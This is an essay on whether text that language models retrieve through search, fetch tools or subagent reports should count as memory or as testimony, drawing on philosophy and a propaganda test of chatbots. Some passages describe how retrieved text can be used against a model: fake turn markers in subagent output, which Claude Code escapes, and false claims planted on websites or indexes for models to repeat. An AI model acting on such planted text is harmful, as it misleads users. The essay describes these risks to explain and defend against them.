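# Retrieved documents and agent reports as testimony to language models

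## What a model receives when it searches

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it answers questions by producing words in this way. What it learned stays fixed once training ends, so developers give it tools. It can send a query to a search engine, open a web page, read notes from an earlier session, or pass part of a job to another model and read its report. Each of these brings in claims that someone or something else made. Philosophers who study testimony ask what one person may reasonably believe on another's word. On the testimony view of search, the same question applies to a model and the text it fetches, and the model should believe a fetched claim only as far as its source deserves.

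### One question, step by step

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives a short worked example in which someone wants to know when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born.

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent events, current prices, and facts about people or companies that might have changed, and answers directly when a request relies on established facts. Shannon's birth date looks like an established fact, so the model in the example may well have had an answer before it searched. A developer can make the model search more or less often through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation.

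Next the model writes a query, "claude shannon birth date", and Anthropic's servers run it. A question about a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while a comparison of several companies can take ten or more. A search engine normally returns a ranked list, but the example shows only one entry, Wikipedia's article on Shannon. The entry includes the article's web address, title and content, and the date the site was last updated. No field names the author or records how the author learned Shannon's birth date.

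The model does not control how search results are ranked, and it often has little control over which sites can appear in them. Developers can judge sources before the model reads anything, by limiting a search to certain domains or blocking others. OpenAI's similar tool accepts up to 100 domains on such a list. One of the company's code samples, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows the World Health Organization and four American medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Under those settings, the Shannon article would not have reached the model.

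The model may rely on the search result alone, or it may open the page. OpenAI's reasoning models have separate actions for running a search, opening a page and finding a passage within it. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude opens a page through a fetch, in which the company's servers retrieve the full text at an address and pass it to the model. This text can differ from what a human visitor would see. The servers may supply a stored copy that is older than the live page. They cut off text that exceeds a limit the developer has set, and they cannot handle sites that build their pages with JavaScript in the visitor's browser.

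The text may be cut further to reduce cost. Models read text as tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a token is about four characters, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper is about 125,000. In recent versions of both tools, Claude can write and run a short program that filters the fetched text and passes on only the part it selects as relevant. OpenAI gives developers a low, medium or high setting for how much of the search results the model gets. These are sensible ways to save money, but they can easily remove an author's caveat.

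The remaining text is added to the rest of the model's input, and the model writes its answer. **Retrieval** means fetching outside text and placing it in the model's input while the model works on an answer. A model uses retrieval when it looks up Shannon's birthday in the Wikipedia article, but not when it produces the date from training.

In the example, Claude answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a citation: the article's address, its title, and up to 150 characters of the cited text. The quoted passage gives his dates of birth and death and breaks off early in a list of his professions, without mentioning a birthplace. Petoskey may come from further down the article, or the model may have learned it in training, and the citation doesn't show which. OpenAI gives developers a complete list of the addresses a model consulted and notes that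 this list is often longer than the list of citations, so a page may have influenced an answer without being cited.

### Whose words the context holds

A model's **context** is all the text it has in front of it when it writes, as opposed to what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. For the Shannon question, the context holds the developer's instructions, a description of the search tool, the user's question, the model's own query, and the text from Wikipedia. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the term similarly and says that the system prompt, messages, tool results and tool descriptions all count toward one limit, which is a million tokens on most current Claude models. Anthropic calls the context a "working memory", and one view of retrieval takes that sort of comparison literally and treats an outside store of information as part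 of the user's mind.

Much of this text comes from people other than the user. In *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, Anthropic tells readers that they are "not the only author filling" the context window. In one of its examples, Claude writes a note on a Tuesday, when the user states a preference, and the software inserts it on Thursday into a new conversation, before the user's first message. Anthropic also lets developers supply search results, either as tool output or directly inside a user's message. In both cases, the model cites the source and title that the developer wrote. A user's message can therefore contain a passage written by a stranger and labeled by the developer.

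On larger jobs, a model can also receive reports written by other model runs. In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to other agents that run in parallel. An **orchestrator** is a model that divides a task among other model runs and combines what they return. A **subagent** is a model run that an orchestrator starts for part of a task and that returns a report. For example, an orchestrator comparing ten companies might start one subagent to research each company.

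Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a subagent ordinarily starts without the orchestrator's conversation and works from its own instructions and the prompt it receives. The subagent may go through dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the orchestrator, which may summarise that message again in its answer to the user. The orchestrator therefore has a sentence about the fourth company, but it has the article or filing behind that sentence only if the subagent copied it into the report.

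The software labels each piece of text by its source, such as a tool result or a user's message. But the labels, the model's instructions and other people's words all reach the model in one sequence of text, and text can imitate a label. To guard against this, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scans a subagent's report before the orchestrator processes it. If a line begins with the marker that opens a user's or an assistant's turn, the software inserts a backslash so that the line can't be mistaken for a new turn in the conversation. It leaves the subagent's wording unchanged.

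The remaining source of the answer is the model's training. According to Anthropic's lesson, the facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text. Those facts also came from text that other people wrote, and the model ordinarily has no record of which text each one came from. When a fetched page matches what the model learned in training, as it probably does about Shannon, a reader cannot tell which of the two produced the answer.

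### Being told and checking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses "testimony" to mean anything a person learns from a speaker's say-so, in or out of court. This includes much of what people know about history, science and other people. **Testimony** in this sense is a claim received from another source that, if believed, is believed because that source made it. For example, Gretchen says that the bakery is closed, and her neighbour believes it because she said so. The definition leaves open whether the source has to be a person who vouches for the claim, which matters for search results and the output of other models.

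**Warrant** is whatever makes it reasonable to believe a claim. (The Encyclopedia mostly calls this "justification".) If a friend with a long record as a reliable sports reporter tells you last night's score, her record helps warrant believing it. Warrant doesn't guarantee truth, since she may have misread the scoreboard this once, and a claim can be true without warrant, as when a random guess at the score is correct.

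A **defeater** is a reason that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief. The Encyclopedia borrows a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which an eye doctor tells a patient, Persia, that her eye drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She walks out and sees a badger in the parking lot. The doctor's warning removes her warrant for believing the badger is there because it gives her a reason not to trust her eyes, even though it is not evidence that the parking lot is free of badgers. In Lackey's version, the drops have had no effect and there really is a badger, but Persia still should not have ignored the doctor. A defeater can therefore remove warrant even when it is misleading. The few details that accompany a search result can also act as defeaters. If a page gives a share price and the site was last updated two years ago, the date is a defeater for taking the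 figure as today's price, even if the price happens not to have changed.

The same belief can rest on a source's claim or on one's own check. The Encyclopedia gives David Owens's example of a mathematical theorem that one person has proved and another believes because the first person said so. Both may be right, and both may be reasonable. But learning that the first person is prone to mistakes weakens the second person's only reason for believing the theorem, while the first can recheck the proof line by line. The second person can also work through the proof, and will then believe the theorem on new grounds.

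A model's answers often combine the two. Another of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to search for the current share prices of Apple and Alphabet and calculate which has the better price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by earnings per share). Claude has to take the prices and earnings from whoever published them. It can do the division itself and repeat it if the result looks odd, but repeating it won't show whether a price is wrong.

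When a model opens a second page, it gains another source, which may give it much better grounds for believing a claim, but it is still taking the claim on someone's word. The same is true when it compares the page with what it learned in training, because that also came from what others wrote. A model with the right tools can check some claims directly, for instance by adding up a column of figures or running a piece of code to see whether it works. It can seldom do this for births, prices, court rulings and most of what people search for, so it either relies on a source or does without the claim.

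### What "believe" means, and the question

Some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research. The paper leaves the question open and examines what the systems do and how they affect people and other agents. This report also defines belief by what a model does, so a model believes a claim if it relies on the claim in answering and acting. A model that writes "Wikipedia gives 1916" for Shannon's birth year has only reported the date. If it then works out that he was 84 when he died in February 2001, it has relied on the date. Readers who reject all talk of belief in machines can replace "believes" with "relies on" and still ask how far the reliance is warranted. For example, an autopilot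 that follows a blocked speed sensor relies on it too much, whether or not autopilots have beliefs.

How much should a model rely on a retrieved claim, and on what grounds? The answer matters little for Shannon's birthday, and the article is very probably right. But the same steps can retrieve the dose of a drug, the deadline for an appeal or a rumour about a company's solvency, perhaps with only a web address, a title and a date by which to judge it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing such a claim. Reductionists require other evidence that the source is reliable, while anti-reductionists allow belief by default unless there is a reason for doubt.

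## Otto's notebook and the view that retrieval is memory

The dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists matters for retrieval only if a retrieved page is testimony, which someone could deny. People recall an address without asking each time whether to trust their memory, and perhaps a model that looks something up in a store of documents is doing much the same thing. The best-known argument for treating an outside store as memory concerns a man named Otto and his notebook.

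### A museum on 53rd Street

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

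Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because his notebook entry explains his walk in the same way that her memory explains hers. A critic might reply that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the museum after reading it. But nobody says that Inga first believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it, and Otto uses his notebook just as routinely. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inward, who walks to 51st Street because he once wrote down that address by mistake.

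**Extended memory** is an outside store that works for its user so much like memory that it counts as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information in it without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

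Clark and Chalmers are sure that the first three criteria matter and call the fourth "arguable", since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception. For retrieval, though, the fourth may be the most important. It explains why Otto's automatic trust isn't foolish. When he reads the address, he is relying on a judgment he has already made.

Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these standards for anyone who was not unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, adds the condition that a person does not usually give information from extended memory the critical scrutiny they give other people's opinions. Clark thinks mobile access to Google fails this condition.

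### The index that engineers call memory

Machine learning researchers also use the word "memory". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. It calls the language model's parameters, or weights, "parametric memory" and the index of documents that the system searches "non-parametric memory". The index held a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. *Retro-li* (2024), a paper on retrieval from smaller stores, still uses these terms.

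One of their experiments comes close to the story of Twin Otto. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each post, first with an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia and then with one from 2018. When the index matched the year, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It named only 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. They did not retrain the model between runs, so the index determined most of the answers, much as the notebook determined where Otto walked.

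This fits the first three features fairly well. The system consulted its index for every question, could reach it easily, and gave answers that mostly followed what it retrieved. It also drew on its parameters. In a standard question set, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. But the fourth feature is missing. Wikipedia's editors may have endorsed the sentences in the index, but the model had no part in that. Lewis and colleagues warn that Wikipedia, like any outside source, will probably never be entirely factual. Otto's notebook can also contain errors, but he made them himself.

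The engineers' term accurately describes where the information is stored and how the system retrieves it, but doesn't specify whose judgment the system relies on when it uses the information.

### The argument for testimony

The argument that a fetched page is testimony starts from the missing feature.

1. The model did not write the page or endorse its contents before fetching it.
2. The person who did write it may be mistaken or may be trying to deceive.
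3. When a claim comes from someone who may err or deceive, how reasonable it is to believe the claim depends on how reliable that person is.
4. Ordinary recall does not bring in a new person whose reliability matters.
5. So a model should treat a fetched page as testimony and not as something it remembers.

Premise 1 holds for almost everything on the web, although an agent reading its own notes is a harder case. Premise 2 is hard to deny. Anti-reductionists can accept premise 3, because the source's reliability matters on their view too. They hold that a hearer loses the right to believe a speaker on learning that the speaker is probably wrong.

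Premise 4 needs more care. Memory can go wrong, and people sometimes have good reason to doubt it. Inga might have had too much to drink, and Clark notes that a clever experimenter can give people false memories. Much of what people remember also came from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who remembers visiting the CN Tower in Toronto as a child, but only because their parents later told them about it. If the parents turn out to have confused two trips, the memory loses its support. So the reliability of other people can matter for a remembered belief. But remembering doesn't make a person rely on anyone new. If Inga learned the address from a friend, she began relying on that friend when she first believed it, not when she recalled it on the way to the museum. A model that opens a page, by contrast, starts relying on an author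 it wasn't relying on before.

A defender of the memory view can object that this argument relies too heavily on premise 1, since Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is required. If it isn't, the open web would count as part of the memory of a model that searches before every answer and believes whatever it finds, because the web would have the three remaining features. A more careful model that doubted some pages would have a smaller memory. This is a strange result if the aim is to decide what a model should believe, because a model would become entitled to trust the web by believing it uncritically.

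But Clark and Chalmers wanted to know when information outside the head plays the role of a belief, and beliefs can be badly supported or even false, like Twin Otto's belief that the museum is on 51st Street. Their account could be right about the gullible model even though the model has no good reason to believe most of what it has taken in.

### Stores that other people can reach

Sterelny (2004), in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, criticises Clark and Chalmers. In the passages that Clark quotes, he contrasts signals inside the body with information in shared space. The parts of a body cooperate, and evolution has favoured reliable communication between them, whereas perception works amid "active sabotage by other agents". A cat crossing a lawn stops to check that the way is as safe as it looks, and people likewise check information from shared space in ways they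 don't check their own memories. This criticism applies with more force to the web than to notebooks.

Someone who wanted to sabotage Otto's notebook would have to get hold of it and imitate his handwriting. Anyone with a website can put a false claim where a search engine might find it, and a company may profit if models repeat the claim to its customers. Lewis and colleagues see an advantage in letting people change the information their system uses by editing the index, but this also helps anyone with access who wants to mislead the system.

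Clark accepts that outside stores are vulnerable but denies that this keeps them out of the mind. People often don't check for changes around them. Viewers of a short film can miss a major change to the scene while they attend to something else, and Clark thinks this happens because the brain treats the visible world as a dependable substitute for memory. He cares about the normal level of risk and takes people's habits of checking as a good guide to it. If Otto noticed that someone was altering his entries and became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind.

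That defence works well for the notebook but less well for the web. Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, observes that he doesn't automatically endorse the first site in a Google search but checks it against others. He sees a tension here for the extended mind view, because the more a person checks an outside source, the more reliable it becomes for them and the less it resembles memory. He tries to resolve this by looking for checks that take no extra attention, which might be a by-product of how a neural network processes information or might be found in the environment. Both ideas apply to language models. A model may have learned in training to discount certain kinds of page without a separate checking step, and a developer who restricts search to approved domains has done some of the checking in advance.

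The contrast between inside and outside is also less sharp for a model than for a cat. False text can get into a model's weights through its training data, and evolution has not made that route reliable. Sterelny's point is therefore a good reason for a model to be cautious about the web, but it does not show that what the model learned in training is safe.

Sterelny later softened his position. In *Minds* (2010) he says that the extended mind picture is not false, but that its cases are extreme examples of the much more common practice of building tools and stores of information to support intelligent action. A search engine could well provide this kind of support without being anyone's memory.

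### A company's own database

The argument for testimony looks weaker when the store is private. Suppose an airline gives its customer service model a database of baggage rules. Staff approve each entry, outsiders can't edit the database, and the model consults it before every answer about baggage. Such a database is much closer to Otto's notebook than to the web. Clark and Chalmers allow that certain files on a person's computer may count as part of that person's beliefs.

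One could reasonably say that the airline remembers its baggage rules through this database. The airline's staff made the rules and endorsed the entries, so even the fourth feature is present for the airline as a whole. The model, by contrast, relies on the staff who wrote and approved the entries. If they forgot to update the weight limit in March, the model will give customers the old one.

Clark and Chalmers might not accept this division between the model and the staff, since they think other people can also be part of someone's mind. A person's beliefs might lie partly with a secretary or an accountant, given enough trust, reliance and access. But if the accountant is embezzling, whether the client was reasonable to believe the accounts depends on the accountant's record and any warning signs, not on whether the accounts were part of the client's mind. Similarly, the airline's model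 may be entirely reasonable to rely on its database without checking each entry, because people whose job is to know the rules have already checked them.

### Eavesdroppers and old diaries

Another objection comes from philosophers of testimony. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. A speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and on Moran's account this gives the listener a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. As Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, explains in her comments on his later work, Moran wants the theory of testimony to cover the normative relations between speaker and addressee, which include what a speaker answers for. Edward Hinchman similarly treats telling as an invitation to trust. Philosophers call these assurance views. On such a view,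 a web page may not be testimony to a model at all. Its author was usually writing for people and gave the model no assurance. (Whether a page of search results asserts anything to anyone is a further question.)

People are often in this position. Suppose a railway clerk tells a passenger that the 9:40 is cancelled, and a woman behind him in the queue overhears. If the clerk is wrong, the passenger can complain that the clerk misled him, while the woman has a weaker complaint or none. She can still reasonably change her plans based on what she heard if the clerk is likely to know and has no reason to lie. But she must be more careful than the passenger about context, because he may have been asking about Sunday's trains. A model should take the same care when it finds a page written for specialists or for readers in another country.

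Imagine a farmer who records in a diary, written only for himself, that frost killed his beans on the third of May. When he rereads the entry the next spring to decide when to plant, he uses the diary much as Otto uses his notebook. A historian who reads the same entry two centuries later has to ask whether he wrote it that night or weeks afterwards, and whether he might have blamed the frost for his own neglect. Of the two, only the farmer had judged the claim to be true before reading it. Clark makes a related point about Otto: other people could read his notebook, but they wouldn't endorse its contents more or less automatically, as he does.

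A defender of the assurance view could say that the historian and the woman in the queue have evidence, and that nobody has told them anything. But they still need grounds for thinking that the evidence is good, and the most important grounds concern the farmer and the clerk. If anything, the assurance view makes things harder for a reader whom the author did not address, because that reader can't rely on the author's promise. The objection may show that a web page isn't testimony in Moran's sense, but all of these cases are testimony in the broader sense, and in all of them the reader or listener has to consider the source.

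### Whether a model can be a hearer

A more radical objection is that a language model can't be a hearer at all. On Moran's account, a hearer recognises the speaker's intention and treats it as a reason to believe. Perhaps a model recognises nothing and has no beliefs, in which case nobody can tell it anything.

If this is right, it counts against the memory view just as much. Otto's notebook matters to Clark and Chalmers because Otto wants to see an exhibition and has a belief about where it is. A system without beliefs may store information, but it has no extended memory in their sense.

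It is also unclear what abilities a hearer needs. Three-year-olds learn from what their parents tell them, although they have had little chance to find out how reliable their parents are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standard objection to reductionism, and some philosophers respond by requiring adults, but not young children, to have positive reasons for trusting a speaker. The example shows that someone can be a hearer without being able to assess a speaker, but it doesn't show that a model is a hearer. It also doesn't justify a model in trusting sources as a child trusts parents, since a model may have a good deal of information about how websites make money, which bears on how reliable they are.

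Even if the objection succeeds, developers still need to decide which pages should change a model's answers. Suppose the user is the only hearer, and the model is an instrument that carries the author's words to them. The user then relies on an author whose page they have probably never seen. Someone has to judge whether the page deserves that reliance, and often only the model processes the page before the user acts on the answer.

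### One address in three places

Suppose a user asks a model where the Museum of Modern Art is. The answer "It is on 53rd Street" could come from the model's weights, a tour company's database, or a website new to the model.

If the address comes from the model's weights, the model's position is closest to Inga's. On the memory view, it should check whether it has recalled the address correctly, whether it has confused the museum with another, and whether the museum may have moved since training. On the testimony view, it can't evaluate the writers it learned the address from, because it has no record of them. It can only estimate how often it is right about facts of this sort. It is likely to be right about a famous museum's address, because many writers have given it, but not about the address of a small gallery in a provincial town.

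On the memory view, a model using the tour company's database should check that it has the right record and that nobody has tampered with it. On the testimony view, it should also ask who entered the address, how they would know it, and when they last checked. It needn't do this for every entry. A company that takes visitors to the museum each week will soon discover a wrong address, which is a reason to trust the addresses of all the places on its tours. It is a weaker reason to trust the database's entries on the museum's history.

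The two views differ most over the unknown website. By Clark and Chalmers's own conditions, the site is not part of the model's memory, so their account doesn't cover whether the model should believe it. Someone who still called it memory would have the model check that it fetched the whole page and picked out the right passage, but a false page would pass those checks as easily as a true one.

On the testimony view, what the model should check depends on when hearers may believe what they are told, which is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence that reductionists require must not ultimately rest on testimony. A language model can hardly ever meet that standard, since nearly everything it knows about websites comes from what people wrote. A reductionist who wants to advise models will probably have to relax the standard and accept, for example, other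 sources' reports of a site's record. Anti-reductionists let the model believe the address by default, though some require it to watch for defeaters.

Critics think this default is too generous. In one of their examples, from Jennifer Lackey, a person sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, in which the aliens seem to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no reason to doubt or to trust the report, and the critics say that believing it would be irrational. A model that opens an unknown website is closer to this reader than to Otto, although the website is seldom as mysterious as the aliens' notebook, because a model can have a lot of information about what kinds of people put up websites and why.

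The choice between the views matters most when the answers conflict. Suppose the model recalls 53rd Street and the unknown site gives 51st. On the memory view, the model has two conflicting memories and might reasonably prefer the newer one, which is the site's. On the testimony view, it should look for a reason to think the site's author knows better than the many people who have written 53rd Street. If the site belongs to the museum and announces a move, there is such a reason, and the model should accept 51st. If the site is a stranger's travel blog, the blogger more likely made the same mistake as Twin Otto.

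## What a page of search results asserts

A travel blog that puts the Museum of Modern Art on 51st Street would normally reach a model first as one entry in a list of search results, and the model might answer from the list without opening the blog. The entry has a title, a short extract called a snippet, and a position in the ranking. Many search engines also put a language model's summary above the list. These parts come from different people and programs, so a model that relies on a results page needs to know who, if anyone, is making each claim.

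### Titles, snippets, ranks and summaries

A search result's title usually comes from the website, but it can differ from the headline a visitor sees. For example, the headline of Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), an article on the news site The Media Copilot, credits the finding to NPR, the American public broadcaster. The title in the page's code, which browsers and search engines commonly display, stops at "propaganda", so someone who sees only that title doesn't learn where the finding came from.

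Software usually picks the snippet from the page's text, often because its words match the query. The author wrote the words but didn't choose where the snippet begins and ends. Suppose a local newspaper writes, "The council denied reports that the bridge will close on Monday." If the snippet starts after "that", a driver who reads it would expect the bridge to close, which the newspaper never claimed.

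Search engines rank pages by features that help predict which ones people will find relevant or useful, such as whether the search terms appear, how many other sites link to the page, and how long visitors stay. A false page can be very relevant, for instance to someone looking for the page that started a hoax. Nobody has stated that the first result is true, but Narayanan and De Cremer (2022) argue that people treat search algorithms as if they were asserting the content at the top, and call what people accept in this way "bent testimony".

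A high rank can still be evidence that a page is accurate. A long queue outside a bakery is some evidence that the bread is good, although nobody in the queue has said so, and weaker evidence if the bread is free. Similarly, a high rank is better evidence if the search engine favours sites with good records of accuracy than if it favours sites that get many clicks.

The summary contains new sentences, so it can make a claim that no author made. If one page says that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults and another discusses its use in children, a summary may combine them into the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure in children. Abu-Fadel cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. According to the paper, about 11% of the factual claims in these summaries had no support in the pages cited alongside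 them, though some of those claims may be true.

### Results as instrument readings

One could treat a results page like a thermometer and trust it as far as its record allows. Freiman and Miller (2020) discuss two versions of this idea in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* Ernest Sosa thinks people learn from instruments and from speakers in much the same way, by relying on something that regularly indicates the truth. It has to be reliable, but they don't first have to work out that it is. Sanford Goldberg, by contrast, says a person's reliance on a thermometer is only as good as their own grounds for it, such as its track record or reasons to trust the manufacturer.

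Freiman and Miller object that Sosa leaves out how instruments become reliable. They draw on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early thermometers with different fluids, such as water and mercury, agreed at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them using theories about what might cause the discrepancy, then used the best as standards for the next generation. Even atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, and the people who keep standard time average and recalibrate them.

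Search engines will probably all return the right birth year for Claude Shannon, but that is little evidence of how well they identify who shelled a building last week. It is also unclear whether anyone has calibrated a search ranking for truth. A search company can more easily observe whether users click on a result or search again than find out whether what they read was correct.

On Goldberg's version, a model needs evidence that this search engine's snippets are usually accurate on questions of this kind before it believes one. Sosa would require only that they are in fact reliable. Search results don't normally come with accuracy figures. A snippet is better evidence for the weaker claim that a page contained certain words when the search engine last indexed it.

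Habgood-Coote, in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, considers whether a search engine is a source of testimony or, following the philosopher Jessie Munton, a device that filters for relevance. A filter is like a librarian who points to the shelf on Napoleon without endorsing the books on it. On this account, a snippet is a reason to open a page but not yet a reason to believe the snippet's contents.

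Filters can also select the wrong pages. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia in fact shelled, the pages that best match the wording may be those that repeat the false premise, when the person needs one that corrects it.

### Testimony from the author or the company

If a snippet is its author's testimony, the search engine is a messenger. Freiman and Miller describe a patrol officer, Constable Azoulay, who wonders how his wife Betty is. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and Betty's answer, "I'm fine", comes back the same way. Betty is responsible for whether that is true, and the others only for passing the message on accurately.

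Snippet software sometimes cuts an author off mid-sentence. If the author wrote "I'm fine, apart from the fever," the snippet may show only "I'm fine." So on this account, before a model believes a snippet, it needs reason to think that the extract preserves what the author claimed, as well as whatever grounds hearers ordinarily need for trusting an author. Reductionists and anti-reductionists dispute what those ordinary grounds are, but even an anti-reductionist should treat an ellipsis as a defeater if the missing words could easily have reversed the meaning.

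Perhaps the search company is testifying as well. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012), a reply to an article published that year by the philosopher Thomas Simpson, criticises the article for implying that a search engine is a "surrogate expert", that it is responsible for the contents of what it searches, or that it gives testimony itself. This criticism seems right for a plain list of links, since a company can hardly vouch for every page on the web, but it is less convincing for a summary written by the company's own software.

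A court in Munich recently found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Google, which has long denied being a publisher, had argued that it warns users about possible errors and that they can check the answers themselves. The liability doesn't show that Google asserted the claims, because someone can be liable for harm they didn't do themselves, as a dog's owner can be when the dog bites someone.

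*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. If so, a model should check whether anyone at the company accepts responsibility for a summary, and a warning that the summary may be wrong suggests that nobody fully does. A court can impose responsibility on a company that has not accepted it.

This condition is probably too strict if it covers every reason for belief. Suppose a summary tool had been right on thousands of similar questions and its maker had since gone bankrupt. Nobody would be left to accept responsibility, but the tool's record would still be a reason to believe its answers.

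### Quasi-testimony

Freiman and Miller look for a position between those who treat machines and human speakers alike and those who think that only people can testify. **Quasi-testimony** is output that resembles a human assertion but has no speaker who vouches for it. Their definition applies to words that a machine produces in a particular context of use, and it has two parts:

1. People designed the machine to produce the output in a way that is sufficiently like testimony in how the audience experiences it.
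2. The output conforms to a norm that depends on, or is sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in the same context.

An automated departure announcement at an airport is Freiman and Miller's typical case of quasi-testimony. It uses the words an employee would use, and passengers expect the airport to have made sure it is accurate. Freiman and Miller call this attitude "quasi-trust". It differs from mere reliance because it includes a view of how the system ought to work, not only a prediction from its past behaviour. A date stamp on a photograph also counts as quasi-testimony, but the photograph itself and a heartbeat trace do not, because they aren't linguistic.

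Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler propose a stricter test, on which a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. A machine's message can arguably be insincere. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that the number in a call centre's message, "your call is third in line", may be one the designers chose to stop callers from hanging up. But the test would exclude the airport announcement, and Freiman and Miller see no good reason to call the same words an assertion when an employee speaks them but not when a computer does.

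By their definition, a rank is not quasi-testimony because it is a position in a list, not a linguistic output. A snippet is harder to classify. A human author wrote its words and the machine only selected them, so it is probably better to treat it as the author's testimony, possibly distorted in transmission. A summary fits the first condition well, but whether it fits the second depends on the standards its makers hold it to.

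In 2017, Boaz Miller and Isaac Record tried to set such standards for autocomplete, the search suggestions that appear as a person types, which they analysed as a form of testimony. According to Freiman and Miller, the 2017 work sets out what responsible autocomplete would have to do and concludes that full automation can't achieve it, so people have to exercise some judgment. A similar standard for snippets might forbid cuts that remove a negation or an attribution. A model with reliable information that a search engine met this standard could reasonably give more weight to its snippets.

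In 2020, Freiman and Miller described machine assertion as scripted in advance and restricted to particular contexts, and said they would need to rethink quasi-testimony if machines came to make unscripted assertions. Language models now make such assertions every day in summaries. Freiman (2024) proposes the term "AI-testimony" for the output of conversational systems. The output must have propositional content, the system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and people must experience it as similar to a human's.

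None of these three conditions requires accuracy. In June 2026, the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported an error that could easily meet all three. A reader who classifies a summary as AI-testimony must therefore still decide whether to believe it. On Freiman and Miller's account, the reader should consider whether the system's makers hold it to a norm of accuracy, and whether it meets that norm on questions like the one the reader asked.

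### Thirty false narratives

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, published a test of six chatbots and four search engines. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR ran the questions and collected 180 chatbot responses, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries. (The Media Copilot's AI system drafted the article about the test, and Abu-Fadel edited it.)

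In June, Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

Overall, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses (7%), with the rest somewhere in between. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure when its relevant links offered only false information, as 18 of 120 pages did (15%). The AI summaries debunked most of the narratives but failed more often than the ordinary links.

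Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The poor overall result for summaries is therefore a weak guide to the accuracy of Google's. The search engines also showed summaries for different sets of questions, and some sets may have been harder.

Google objected that many of the responses classed as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and not representative. The second objection is fair when the question is how often search goes wrong in everyday use, but it matters less for a model that may well be asked a question propagandists have prepared for.

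The comparison between chatbots and links is harder to interpret. A page of links passes if one relevant link out of several has accurate information, even if a reader would probably click on another. This standard is lenient towards search engines, yet they still failed about twice as often as the chatbots. But all 30 narratives were false, so a chatbot that disputed everything would have got a perfect score. The test would need to include some true but surprising claims to show that chatbots can tell true claims from false ones.

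Timing probably helped the chatbots too. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that models begin to cite debunks and reliable reporting as they appear, and that its regular audits test claims in the month they are spreading. Some of the narratives in the NPR test were months old. One of the regular audits, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. Those were older systems and a different test, so the drop from 35% to 7% doesn't measure progress.

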